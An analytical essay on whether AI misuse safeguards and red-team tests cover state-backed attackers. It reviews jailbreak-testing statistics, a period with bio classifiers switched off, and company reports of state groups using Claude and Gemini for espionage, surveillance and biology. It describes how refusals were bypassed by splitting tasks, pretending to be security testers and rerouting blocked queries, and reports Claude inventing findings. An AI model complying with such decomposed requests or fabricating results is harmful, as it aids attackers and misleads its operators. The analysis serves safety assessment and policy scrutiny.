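The fourth row uses a standard statistical rule. If something happens at a constant rate and has not happened in 3,000 hours, we can be about 95% confident that it happens less than once per 1,000 hours. That is enough for a verdict about the novice, but the team could still find anywhere from no jailbreaks to about 20 a year. To be 95% confident that the team had less than a 5% chance of finding a jailbreak, a developer would need about 1.2 million hours of unsuccessful red-teaming, or nearly 600 people working full time for a year. A failing verdict here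 therefore means that the test was far too small to show that the team wouldn't get through, not that the team definitely would.

The calculation also omits several things that would make the team's job harder, such as the fact that failed attempts on a live service leave a record and can get an account banned. Clymer and colleagues account for bans separately, by adding time to the red team's score for each one and having a second red team work out how hard it is to open new accounts. They rely on expert judgment for illegal methods, which the red team can't try. Those methods matter more for a state, which can issue real identity documents to its own staff.

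Patching is another obstacle for attackers. Anthropic said it could often fix a jailbreak within one to ten days, although deeper flaws could take weeks or months. In one test, it trained a classifier on variations of the attacks from the first half of a red-teaming exercise, and the success rate of attacks from the second half fell from 11% to 0.53%. But Anthropic can only patch jailbreaks it knows about. It had planned to look for jailbreaks in use through offline monitoring, which runs slower, more powerful classifiers on past traffic. In February 2026, it wrote that it had made this a lower priority because the results were not actionable enough. It also wrote that jailbreaks reported by its own testers had taken longer to fix than it had hoped.

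The team would also lack the grader that participants used to check whether an answer was good enough, though its scientists could judge some answers themselves. Ten people may also waste time rediscovering the same flaws. All these obstacles together would have to raise the time needed to find a jailbreak from 50 hours to more than 20,000 before the team would expect to go a year without finding one.

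### Which "unlikely" judgments need a weak attacker?

Finding a jailbreak is only one way to get help from a model. Anthropic listed seven ways someone could get lasting help with a weapon. It considered a publicly known universal jailbreak the most likely and gave reasons for thinking each of the others improbable or very difficult.

| Route | Anthropic's main reason for limited concern | Does the reason hold for a state program? |
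|---|---|---|
| 1. A publicly known universal jailbreak | Available one day in five to ten, or less | Mostly, but a state need not wait for one |
| 2. A private jailbreak that the attacker finds | Other people would probably find it first | No, if the state employs a skilled team |
| 3. A private jailbreak from someone else | The seller would have to keep it exclusive, and buying it risks detection | No, if the state pays for secrecy or gives the jailbreak to a proxy |
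| 4. A trusted user's exemption from the classifiers | Vetting, monitoring and security requirements | Less well, because a state can set up a real company or hack a customer |
| 5. Stealing the weights | Very hard for the vast majority of attackers | No, because a capable state is in the remaining minority |
| 6. A model that someone else stole and shared | Theft is hard, and Anthropic would notice and act | Less well, because the thief could be a state |
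| 7. Harmless-looking questions that add up to real help | The classifiers should catch them | Less well, because experts know which details they can leave out |

The judgments about private jailbreaks and stolen weights depend most on the attacker being weak. Anthropic argued that a private jailbreak would be useful over a long period only if the attacker found it well before bounty hunters and people who post jailbreaks online. It paid bounties of up to $26,000, or $520 an hour for a jailbreak that takes 50 hours. The top bounty is nearly the entire budget of the novice in the safety case, so a novice could hardly outbid Anthropic. An intelligence agency easily could, and it could also hire people who never intended to claim a bounty.

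By February 2026, Anthropic had raised the maximum to $45,000 and was averaging more than 100 active hackers a month. Together they would match the ten-person team if each spent about four hours a week. Anthropic had also changed its assessment of attackers finding their own jailbreak, from "unlikely" to "plausible" but less likely than using a public one. It argued that jailbreaks often exploit overlapping weaknesses, so fixing a known one may also block some that nobody has reported. This argument does apply to states, because a patch can disable a secret jailbreak by accident, but it does not show how often that happens.

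The forecast about public jailbreaks has held up. In February 2026, Anthropic knew of no jailbreak that had become public since May 2025. Its vendors had found none in private forums either, but Anthropic noted that they may not have gained access to the right ones. A state keeping a jailbreak for its own use would have no reason to advertise it in any forum.

Even this forecast matters less if the attacker is well organized. A novice who comes back with a new question after each lab attempt would keep losing access, but a team could prepare hundreds of questions in advance and ask them all on the one day a jailbreak worked.

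The judgment about stolen weights concerns the share of attackers, so it could be true that the vast majority cannot steal a model even if the few who can would do the most harm. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document, reports that in August 2026 Anthropic still left the most capable state attackers outside the scope of its security and said that no frontier developer can currently stop them. It also reports that Anthropic expects theft to become more attractive as the company closes off other ways of extracting its models' capabilities. Better misuse safeguards may therefore push capable attackers toward theft, the route Anthropic says it cannot defend against the most capable states.

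Route 6 can undermine even a verdict that covers only novices. If a state stole a model and published the weights, or passed them on to a militia, people with no hacking skills could use the model without any classifiers. A developer can decide that its misuse safeguards don't have to stop states, but its verdict about novices still depends on no state stealing the model and sharing it.

### Eleven months without the biological classifiers

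Red-team results apply only where the safeguards are running. In its second Risk Report, published in August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that the classifiers that block biological weapons questions had not run on its human-feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, and that about 50,000 people had access to the platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges.

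The cause was a setting that Anthropic had meant for internal use only. It turned off both the blocking and the logging of flagged requests, so no reviewer saw them. In 2025, Anthropic had written that it would treat a period without working output classifiers as somewhat worse than one with a universal jailbreak available. It had expected such jailbreaks to be available at most one day in five, but the classifiers were off every day for these contractors.

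The lapse undermined the verdict even for the weakest attackers Anthropic considers, called CB-1 actors, who have basic technical backgrounds and are the people the safeguards mainly aim to stop. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 ...", according to a passage that The Next Web quotes. Anthropic added that an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, for example as a red-teamer.

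Anthropic then had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, check everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the remaining 440 came from red-teaming exercises. Employees read the 62, along with 30 red-teaming conversations chosen at random. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

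Anthropic concluded that the lapse was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. Short conversations are reassuring about novices, who are supposed to need weeks of help, but much less so about an expert who needs one or two answers. The Next Web reports no separate judgment about expert teams or states.

The review was also least thorough for red-teaming conversations, where a skilled infiltrator would have been most likely to hide. A spy with a red-teaming job would have had an excuse for asking about weapons, and employees read only 30 of the 378 conversations that the model had flagged from red-teaming exercises. A random sample of that size had at most an 8% chance of including any particular conversation. There is no evidence that such a spy existed, but the review was better at detecting careless misuse by ordinary contractors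 than deliberate misuse by a professional.

Contractors at data-labeling vendors also exploited a flaw in one of the platforms to obtain an API key, a code that gives software access to a model. For about two weeks, the key worked for Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological classifiers, so this case, like the previous one, didn't require spending 50 hours on a jailbreak. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and cut off access within 90 minutes.

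Anthropic raised its February risk verdict on known chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low". It admitted that it had not considered the human-feedback platforms in the original assessment, and that similar problems it didn't know about were now more likely. A state has the resources to look for those problems systematically, while a novice would probably have to find one by chance.

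### What an honest verdict would say about attackers

Evaluators should describe the attacker before giving a pass or fail verdict. The first step in the AI Security Institute's principles, as Clymer and colleagues apply it, is to write down the threat actor and the harmful scenario in detail. The description should include the attacker's scientific training, jailbreaking skill, working hours, money and access to accounts, as well as how many answers the attacker needs. With only a phrase like "realistic resources", readers can't check whether the red team was a fair substitute for the attacker.

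The verdict should then give a separate result for each type of attacker, and "not tested" should be one of the options. The May 2025 evidence would support something like the following:

| Attacker | Result that the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| Individuals and small groups with basic technical training who need weeks of help | Pass where the classifiers are running, with some uncertainty because the red team attacked earlier versions |
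| Expert teams that need only a few answers | Not shown, because the tests focused on universal jailbreaks |
| State programs with full-time jailbreaking teams | Not tested, and the red-team effort was too small to support a pass |

In February 2026, Anthropic gave separate verdicts for known and novel weapons, and specified that its claim about known weapons covered individuals and relatively small teams. However, its verdict of "low" risk for novel weapons, where the attackers are well-resourced programs, relied on the model's limited capabilities, and Anthropic did not claim that its safeguards would stop such a program. A verdict should make clear whether it relies on safeguards or on limited capabilities, because a verdict based on limited capabilities can change as soon as the next model is more capable.

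According to The Next Web's account of the August 2026 report, Anthropic now thinks its models may give significant uplift to the relevant attackers but do not meet the threshold for novel weapons. Under the wording that Anthropic replaced in May, the same finding might well have counted as crossing the threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the document, thezvi (2026) accepts the new focus on models that substitute for scarce experts as a reasonable main scenario, but worries about looking only at that path. Readers need to know both the estimated uplift and the threshold, because a verdict of "below the threshold" depends on how the threshold is defined and doesn't show how much uplift was estimated.

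Fear of helping attackers is a poor reason for a developer to withhold the fact that nobody tested its safeguards against a state-sized team, because a government with such a team can test them itself. Customers, regulators and security agencies would learn the most from that disclosure, since they might otherwise assume that a pass covers every attacker. The developer still has a good reason to withhold the untested jailbreak methods and the particular agents that its classifiers cover, because those details could show attackers where to look for weaknesses. Anthropic keeps the details of its threat models private for this reason.

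## What have state-backed users done with commercial models?

Most of what the public knows about state-backed use of commercial models comes from the companies that sell them. Anthropic and Google publish threat reports that describe the accounts they caught, who they think was behind them, and what those users asked the models to do. The state-backed users in these reports are mostly government hackers, surveillance agencies, and defense or biology researchers. Several of the cases below ended in large thefts of data, but the companies did not find in any of these cases that a state had completed a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon with a model's help.

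### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it named GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group but gives no evidence. The company's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published ten months later, uses the weaker phrase "suspected state-sponsored".

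The operators had built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A person chose a target, and the framework split the attack into small technical tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude. The copies scanned the target's network, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords, and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. People mainly approved each move to the next stage. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

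Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the pace, volume and pattern of requests. This figure describes how the group divided its labor but doesn't measure uplift. A well-resourced state group could have assigned the same tasks to people, and nobody knows how many of the intrusions it would have managed that way. The group also relied mostly on free, publicly available hacking tools.

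The campaign targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, which slowed the operators because they had to check everything. For example, it claimed to have passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as a discovery.

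Claude's refusal training failed in this case. The operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms that were testing their clients' defenses, and each task looked harmless by itself. Monitoring eventually detected the group because of its sustained activity. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them. It did not say when the campaign had started, so outsiders can't tell how long the group went unnoticed. By the time of the bans, the group had apparently handed its access to some victims' networks to other teams, and closing a Claude account doesn't remove an intruder from a network.

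Parts of this account are open to doubt. It is odd that a Chinese state group chose an American service whose owner could watch its activity, when it could have used a Chinese model. The group may have thought Claude was enough of an improvement to justify the risk, or it may not have cared about getting caught. Anthropic also published no technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that other security teams could have used to check the account. Its conclusion that security teams should use more AI for defense also suits its commercial interests. These points don't show that the account is wrong, but both the attribution and the 80 to 90% figure depend on Anthropic's word.

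### State groups on Gemini

Google's security researchers have tracked many government hacking groups for years, which helps them recognize those groups' use of Google's model, Gemini. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) covers the last quarter of 2025 and names groups from China, Iran and North Korea.

The Chinese groups used Gemini mainly for technical work. APT31 posed as a security researcher and had Gemini analyze weaknesses and plan tests against specific American targets. UNC795 used it several days a week to fix code and do research for its intrusions. A group that was probably APT41 pasted in the instructions for open-source tools and asked how to use them. Temp.HEX used it to compile information on people in Pakistan, and similar people soon appeared among the targets of its hacking campaign.

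Iran's APT42 gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona the target would likely talk to. It also used Gemini to debug malicious software. North Korea's UNC2970, whose hackers often pretend to be recruiters, used Gemini to look up job roles and salaries at defense and security companies.

Google says these activities triggered Gemini's safety responses, and that Gemini did not comply when UNC795 asked for capabilities that broke its rules. But much of the help was ordinary, and a classifier could not block a salary search or an explanation of a public tool without also blocking recruiters and students. Google disabled the accounts, but did not say how long each group had been using Gemini before that. It concluded that no state group had achieved "breakthrough capabilities" that fundamentally changed the threat.

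Google's language has since become more urgent. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's next *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a shift toward "industrial-scale" use of AI by attackers. According to Scoop's *Google Threat Report Warns AI-Driven Cyber Operations Are Scaling*, Google had seen Chinese and North Korean groups show strong interest in using AI to find software flaws and write exploits. But these are descriptions rather than measurements, and they cover criminals as well as states.

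The November 16, 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* is subtitled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold". Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that Google had seen attackers find and exploit software flaws with no human involved for the first time. Some comments in the attackers' files were in Russian, but that doesn't show that a state was behind the attacks. The clearest state link is a Chinese group that was building its own automated attack framework, probably for espionage. Suspected Chinese espionage groups were also experimenting with open-source attack tools that run on AI models.

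In another case from the November report, the attackers used an AI product without needing the model's help. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* describes how a suspected North Korean group changed Claude Code's settings files at cryptocurrency companies so that starting the program installed a backdoor. Misuse safeguards can't detect such an attack, because nobody sends the model a harmful request.

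### The suspected Midnight Blizzard operation

The most damaging state operation in Anthropic's September 2026 report is labeled GTG-20006. Anthropic says its attribution is consistent with public reporting linking the operators to Midnight Blizzard, and that their methods and targets fit Russian state espionage. Western intelligence agencies have attributed Midnight Blizzard to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, as Martin (2026) notes in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*. If the attribution is right, the user was a professional state program with its own tools and trained staff, the kind of attacker developers most often leave out of scope.

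The group targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and was especially interested in military drones. It used Claude at every stage, from listing targets and registering websites for fake emails to running commands on victims' systems and organizing hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data.

The group also automated the work of evading detection, which used to take attackers time. Security companies normally respond to new malicious software by updating their products to detect it, and the attackers then have to build something else. GTG-20006 had AI agents test its software against security products and, if it was detected, change and rebuild it until it wasn't. Anthropic says that capable attackers could now, "at least in theory", get around detection faster than defenders can develop it.

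The group copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole a complete software kit for a drone's vision system. It took mail records from at least eight organizations, including a national prosecutor's office, and more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government technology authority. It also broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and used them to send malicious software to guests.

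Anthropic says it disrupted the operation but does not say which safeguard caught it, how the group got Claude to cooperate, or how long Anthropic took to notice. The amount of stolen data suggests that the safeguards did not stop the group early. People still chose each target. In October, the security company TrendAI reviewed the public evidence on state use of AI and also concluded that humans were still directing Russia's campaigns, according to LBC's *Fake faces, stolen secrets and online lies*.

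A Chinese operation in the same report is much harder to classify. Anthropic calls GTG-10007 an espionage operation and says some of the material it collected matched the priorities of state intelligence. But two of the operators were undergraduates at a university in Hunan, and one of them was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company. The group targeted about 50 organizations, including foreign government agencies, and its automated search of network equipment found more than a dozen possible flaws in one month. The operators could have been state contractors, and therefore state proxies, or students building a portfolio. Anthropic banned their accounts but did not say that a government had directed the group.

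### Surveillance, propaganda and conventional weapons

State-backed users also turned to Claude for work that needs neither hacking nor dangerous scientific secrets. The table lists five of the cases Anthropic reported in September 2026.

| User | Anthropic's attribution | What Claude did | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Iranian surveillance units | High confidence that they belonged to paramilitary domestic security bodies | Built tools for identifying people online and a front end for a surveillance database | Refused explicit profiling requests but not many of the requests to build tools |
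| A consultant in Mali | Likely working with the state intelligence service | Served as the main engineering help for a system monitoring about 25 million SIM cards | The ban ended Claude's help, but the system kept running |
| A Russian-speaking media operator in the Central African Republic | A covert operation directed by the Russian state | Wrote daily radio propaganda and helped manage staff | Refused to name real people as militants, but wrote most of the rest |
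| A Chinese defense researcher | Linked to institutions including the Chinese army's Academy of Military Sciences | Built software for jamming radar and choosing air-defense targets, later with Taiwan as the default scenario | Flagged some content; Anthropic banned the accounts after 12 versions of the software |
| An Iran-linked user | "Iran-nexus", with no agency named | Compiled public information on US naval forces into targeting handbooks | Anthropic banned the account after the user had compiled the material |

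Claude often refused openly harmful requests but helped when users divided the same work into innocent pieces. In another Iranian case, it refused nine out of ten overtly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less consistently once the user spread the work over smaller sessions. Much of this work was ordinary software engineering, so a safeguard that checks one request at a time has little evidence of misuse. Anthropic found the same tactic in its weapons cases, including one involving a missile-building cell in northern Yemen.

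These users also had alternatives to Claude. The Malian system ran on models installed on its own computers, and the Chinese researcher connected the targeting software to a model on an internal network. Claude mainly sped up the building of systems that could then operate without it.

### Five biological research cases

Anthropic's September report also includes five cases in which biologists' work could have supported the development of biological weapons. Anthropic wrote that, to its knowledge, no private company had published evidence of this kind before. It did not name the researchers, their institutions or their countries, or claim that any of the researchers intended harm.

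| Case | Research | Alleged state link | Model | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A grant application to make the chikungunya virus spread better and evade immunity | State-sponsored grant, with the work planned at a military institute | Not named | Classifiers blocked the requests |
| 2 | Experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals | None specific to this researcher, who worked in "a credible institutional context" | Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 | Classifiers confined the work to weaker models |
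| 3 | A grant application on how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade immunity | State-associated infectious disease laboratory | Claude Opus 5 | Did not block |
| 4 | A catalogue of venom toxins and software to optimize them | State-supported research program | Not named | Largely did not intervene |
| 5 | Redesign of several toxins by computer | National research program | Not named | Largely did not intervene |

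In the chikungunya case, a classifier blocked the request in May 2026. Anthropic investigated and found an online platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists with links to civilian and military institutions. The platform disguised its location because Anthropic does not offer its service in the countries concerned. When Claude refused a question, the platform sent it to a competitor's model.

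Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. The research continued, and Claude later helped edit documents about it. Those documents described the changes to the virus as a loss of function, whereas the original application had proposed enhancing the virus. The classifiers had worked as designed on the original requests but stopped neither the platform nor the research.

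The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The plan involved mutations associated with adaptation to mammals and airborne spread, and the researcher's group probably had samples of the virus. Anthropic estimates that Claude gave limited help, mostly clerical support with data analysis and study design, because the two models could not do expert-level biology. This is evidence that classifiers can reduce uplift for trained scientists as well as novices, but it also shows their limits, since the researcher kept working on Anthropic's models for weeks.

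The orthopoxvirus case involved a much more capable model. A reseller's customer used Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plan. The classifiers did not flag the work because its stated aim was to weaken the virus. Knowing which viral gene disables an immune defense helps researchers weaken the virus, but it also helps anyone who wants to preserve or strengthen the virus's ability to disable that defense. Producing a weapon would take far more than a grant application, and Anthropic did not show that the laboratory learned anything it couldn't have worked out itself.

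Both toxin projects had largely therapeutic aims, such as new painkillers. They went ahead mostly unhindered "by design", in Anthropic's words, because the classifier was meant to keep novices from getting help with known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and these were trained scientists working on new molecules. The cases are a practical example of what safeguards leave uncovered when they are designed for a narrow set of attackers. The scientists had to get around Anthropic's regional restrictions, but they didn't need a jailbreak.

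### Were the biologists doing weapons work?

There is some evidence that these projects may have been state-sponsored weapons research. The chikungunya work was planned for a military institute, and a deliberate outbreak would be hard to tell from a natural one. The researcher in the fifth case told Claude to keep the identity of the agents vague in progress reports for a national program. In the venom case, Anthropic says international compliance assessments had already raised concerns about that location, that class of toxins, and the use of AI for weapons. The work could also have had a weapons purpose without the scientists knowing it. Anthropic points to Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organization, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive work.

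Most of this evidence also fits civilian science. Governments fund a large share of ordinary biology, so state funding is weak evidence of the work's purpose. Hiding one's location is weak evidence too, because anyone in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve, including vaccine researchers, has to do it to use Claude. A progress report could be vague to keep a weapon secret, but it could also be vague because of rivalry with other laboratories or fear of export controls. The military institute and the compliance assessments are stronger evidence because they concern the particular place. But military institutes also develop vaccines, and outsiders can't check either point without the names.

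Anthropic said it could not tell whether the research was legitimate, because the same experiments can support a vaccine or a weapon. It chose to act anyway because missing a real weapons project could do great harm. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called it "an incredibly nuanced situation" in the New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

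Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable dual-use potential (the results could serve both peaceful and harmful purposes). The five published cases are therefore not typical of how scientists at such institutions use Claude. They show that state-linked researchers want American models for sensitive work and will break the rules to get them, but they do not establish that any of those states has a weapons program or that Claude brought one closer to a weapon.

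Anthropic concludes that classifiers can't be the only safeguard in biology, because they can't reliably infer a scientist's intent from a technical question. It now argues that the most advanced biological capabilities should be available only through trusted access. Its newer models, notably Claude Fable 5, also have stronger safeguards that restrict a wide range of dual-use biology questions.

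### How far to trust company threat reports

A company can report only the misuse it finds. Anthropic's *attack navigator* analyzes 832 accounts that the company found through automated safeguards and its own investigations, and banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Nobody knows how many similar accounts it missed. Martin also notes that the September report gives no figures for how much misuse Anthropic detects overall.

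The missed accounts are unlikely to be a random sample. Google Threat Intelligence Group says it disrupted some campaigns because the attackers made mistakes in their own security. A careful intelligence service would make fewer such mistakes, so the public record probably overrepresents clumsy operations. That record is enough to prove that state-backed groups use commercial models, but not that the most capable states rarely do.

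All the state operations described in the September report used Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious use of its strongest models, Claude Fable and the Mythos class, apart from one case of someone trying to copy a model's abilities. The stronger safeguards on these models may have kept state-backed users away, but those users may instead have lacked access or gone undetected.

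Attribution may also become harder. Anthropic writes that an attack's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it, because AI lets individuals run operations that once required a state's resources. Investigators have to rely more on language, choice of targets, and links to known groups, some of which a careful attacker can fake. Attributions are more convincing when someone outside the company reaches them independently. Microsoft described the hotel Wi-Fi attacks in July 2026, before Anthropic published its account of GTG-20006. In the Central African case, Anthropic began its review after a tip from investigators who track the Wagner Group, and those investigators independently confirmed who was involved. Unlike the GTG-1002 report, the September report also contains technical traces that other security teams can check.

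Each company also sees only part of an operation. Anthropic could see the chikungunya platform send blocked questions to another company's model, but not what the platform's users learned from that model. The automated attack system described in Google's November report used several commercial models and models running on the attackers' own machines. A company may therefore record a successful refusal while the user gets the answer elsewhere.

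Both companies call their response "disruption", which usually means that they banned an account after the user had received some help. How much a late ban achieves depends on the type of harm. In espionage, the harm happens while the attacker is using the model, so a ban can limit further theft but can't recover emails already stolen. A biological weapon would still require months or years of laboratory work after the model had helped to plan it, so catching the user at the planning stage could give governments time to act. Anthropic says it shared its findings on the chikungunya platform with government authorities. A ban alone would not take away the laboratory, scientists or viruses needed to continue the work.

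## How much would a state program gain from a commercial model?

Government hackers and state-funded scientists have gone to some trouble to use commercial models, but their persistence doesn't show how much they gained. The main argument for leaving states out of the attacker scope is that they gain very little:

1. State programs already have experts, laboratories and data.
2. A commercial model therefore adds little to what they can do.
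3. Where a model would help, a state can train its own or download one.
4. Blocking states from commercial models therefore prevents little harm.

The availability of substitutes supports the conclusion on its own. Even if models help state programs a great deal, blocking them achieves little as long as they can get the same help elsewhere. A critic therefore has to show both that the model helps and that the alternatives are worse. Adapting Clymer and colleagues' formula, the harm that blocking prevents per attempt is roughly

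D × (p_c − p_s)

where *D* is the damage from a successful attack, *p_c* is the chance of such an attack with the commercial model, and *p_s* is the chance with the best alternative. Small differences count when the damage is enormous. For an attack that would kill a million people, a difference of one percentage point means 10,000 expected deaths.

Supporters of the exclusion can reply that one percentage point is far too high, because a state that builds a weapon may never use it. Anthropic made a similar point about novel weapons in February 2026. Someone would have to start a prohibited project, succeed, and then release the weapon, deliberately or by accident, and Anthropic found each step plausible but the whole sequence highly unlikely.

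### Established programs and known agents

In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Al Mauroni argues that states with biological weapons programs "could do fine" with old agents such as anthrax, tularemia and pneumonic plague. He was responding to an article by Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson. They wrote that AI companies' focus on lone attackers leaves threats from states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined".

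Mauroni asks why Russia, China, North Korea or Iran would want an AI model to develop a novel agent. An agent that nobody had engineered might be harder to trace to a state, but a mass-casualty attack would leave other evidence. This argument is strong for a program that already makes such agents, because its staff know how to produce them and a model that explains the process adds very little.

The argument is weaker if the state wants something its old agents can't do. Junaid Nabi, a RAND scientist whom Mauroni quotes, worries about adversaries who use AI to design agents that evade detection or defeat treatments. Mauroni would answer that nobody has shown that a particular state wants this. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) offers partial evidence. It cites the US intelligence community's 2026 threat assessment, which concludes that several states probably maintain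 active offensive biological and chemical weapons programs, and adds Anthropic's own judgment that frontier models (the most capable available) could accelerate them. Neither the assessment nor Anthropic's judgment shows that a program has decided to rely on AI.

Mauroni's argument also doesn't cover a state that is only starting a program. He cites five requirements that Milton Leitenberg set out in 2005: an attacker needs the right strain of a pathogen and has to know how to handle it, grow it, store it and scale up production, and disperse it. Mauroni grants that an unrestricted model could help with handling, growing and storing the pathogen, but considers getting the right strain and dispersing it big obstacles.

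Those obstacles are much smaller for a government than for the angry loner Mauroni has in mind. A government may already have dangerous strains in its public health or veterinary laboratories, and its army employs people who design munitions. But a new program may lack staff who have produced an agent at scale and learned from failed batches. Mauroni accepts that a model could help with these steps, so his own account suggests that a new state program might gain more than either a loner or a mature program.

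### What Anthropic's expert tests measured

In June 2026, Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Claude Fable 5, the public version, has extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. A small number of trusted partners can use Claude Mythos 5, which lacks some of those safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two versions states that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Four months earlier, Anthropic had judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet give such actors uplift in making novel weapons.

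The strongest evidence came from a planning exercise with a beneficial goal. Six biologists with PhDs each worked with an expert in using language models, and each pair had 16 hours to design a way to protect rice from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Three of the biologists were plant disease specialists, and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist pairs produced better and more feasible plans than any specialist pair. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had made up for the generalists' missing expertise.

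The sample is very small. If all six teams had been equally good, generalists would have taken the top two places by luck one time in five. Every team also used the model, so the exercise can't show how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it.

Graders also estimated that the same plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, or 72.5 on average. Since 16 hours is two working days, the teams worked about 36 times as fast as the average estimate. That estimate is the graders' opinion and covers only planning. A program that needed one such plan during four years of laboratory work would save a little over three months. It would save much more if it had to redesign its approach after each failed experiment.

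Anthropic also ran trials closer to weapons work. In one, five teams, each with a biologist, an operations expert and a skilled user of language models, planned a catastrophic biological attack. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most steps, with the most in delivery and dissemination, one of the areas where Mauroni expects AI to help least. But reviewers who tested the plans found critical gaps in every one. In a chemical trial, seven chemists with the model did significantly better than three with only the internet. Their plans were plausible on paper but relied on untested physical assumptions and ran into problems of scale that the model could not solve.

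Expert reviewers found that the model made arithmetic errors, invented citations, and presented guesses as confidently as facts. It also carried out plans after identifying flaws in them. These faults could ruin a novice's project, but a trained scientist is more likely to catch them. In the chemical tests, users with more expertise benefited more from the model.

A state's experts can make a model more useful to it, because they know what to ask and which answers to discard. This undermines the argument that a model adds little because states already have experts. A state's laboratories and data may also make a model more useful. In one test, Anthropic gave its models eight graded reports from earlier attempts at designing RNA sequences, along with more time and computing. Mythos 5 improved on most measures, and Anthropic concluded that it becomes more capable when it can learn from new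 data. A state laboratory could supply such data from its own experiments, which few individuals could do.

The tests still provide little evidence about how much the most advanced programs would gain. Anthropic describes the participants as scientists, operations experts, biological defense specialists and experienced users of language models, and doesn't mention anyone who had worked in an offensive state program. Their results are a reasonable guide to what a new program that hires capable young scientists would gain. A program with decades of secret data and veteran staff might gain less from the model's knowledge of published research, though its staff could still save time on analysis and planning.

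### Large uplift below the threshold

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons, although it called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. This is compatible with a finding of uplift, because CB-2 now covers only models that can replace a rare specialist, while uplift also includes making a team faster or more likely to succeed. A tireless assistant who has read the whole literature could do both for a research group without being able to replace its leading scientist.

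The reviewers' complaints support this reading. They found Mythos 5 good at combining and extending published work, but it rarely produced ideas they considered new, and its strategic judgment was poor. Anthropic gave these weaknesses as the main reasons for its verdict. The company still thought the model could probably accelerate expert teams working on novel biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success", and that it might already replace world-class experts in a few areas.

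A state program that already employs such a specialist could still use the extra speed, so a model below CB-2 could be useful to a state.

An outside assessment of the next version, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2. But it criticizes Anthropic for relying on possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed help with chemical weapons, and for not having outsiders check the verdict. The reviewers also suspect that one automated test gave the model too little computing. The test allowed a million tokens (the units of text a model processes), which cost about $50, and they estimated that the people the model competed against had two to ten times as many resources. If they are right, the test may understate what a state could get from the model, since a state could easily spend thousands of times more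 than $50.

### Saving labor in cyber operations

A skilled hacking service can gain a lot from a model even if its staff learn nothing new from it. Anthropic measures uplift in cyber operations by speed, scale and depth, and all three depend on labor as well as knowledge. An intelligence service usually has more potential targets than its staff can attack. If a model takes over scanning, writing routine code and sorting stolen files, the same staff can pursue more targets at once.

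The GTG-1002 campaign gives a rough idea of how much time a state program could save. In one example, the operator needed at most ten minutes to review work that had taken Claude one to four hours. A person doing the work at Claude's pace would finish two to eight such tasks in an eight-hour day, while someone who only reviewed them could check 48. The real gain would be smaller because of the time lost to Claude's invented results.

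Speed also matters, because a software flaw is useful to attackers only until the victim installs a fix. Even a skilled state program may be too late if it needs two weeks to write an exploit. The suspected Midnight Blizzard operators presumably knew how to rebuild their malware themselves, but automating the work was still faster.

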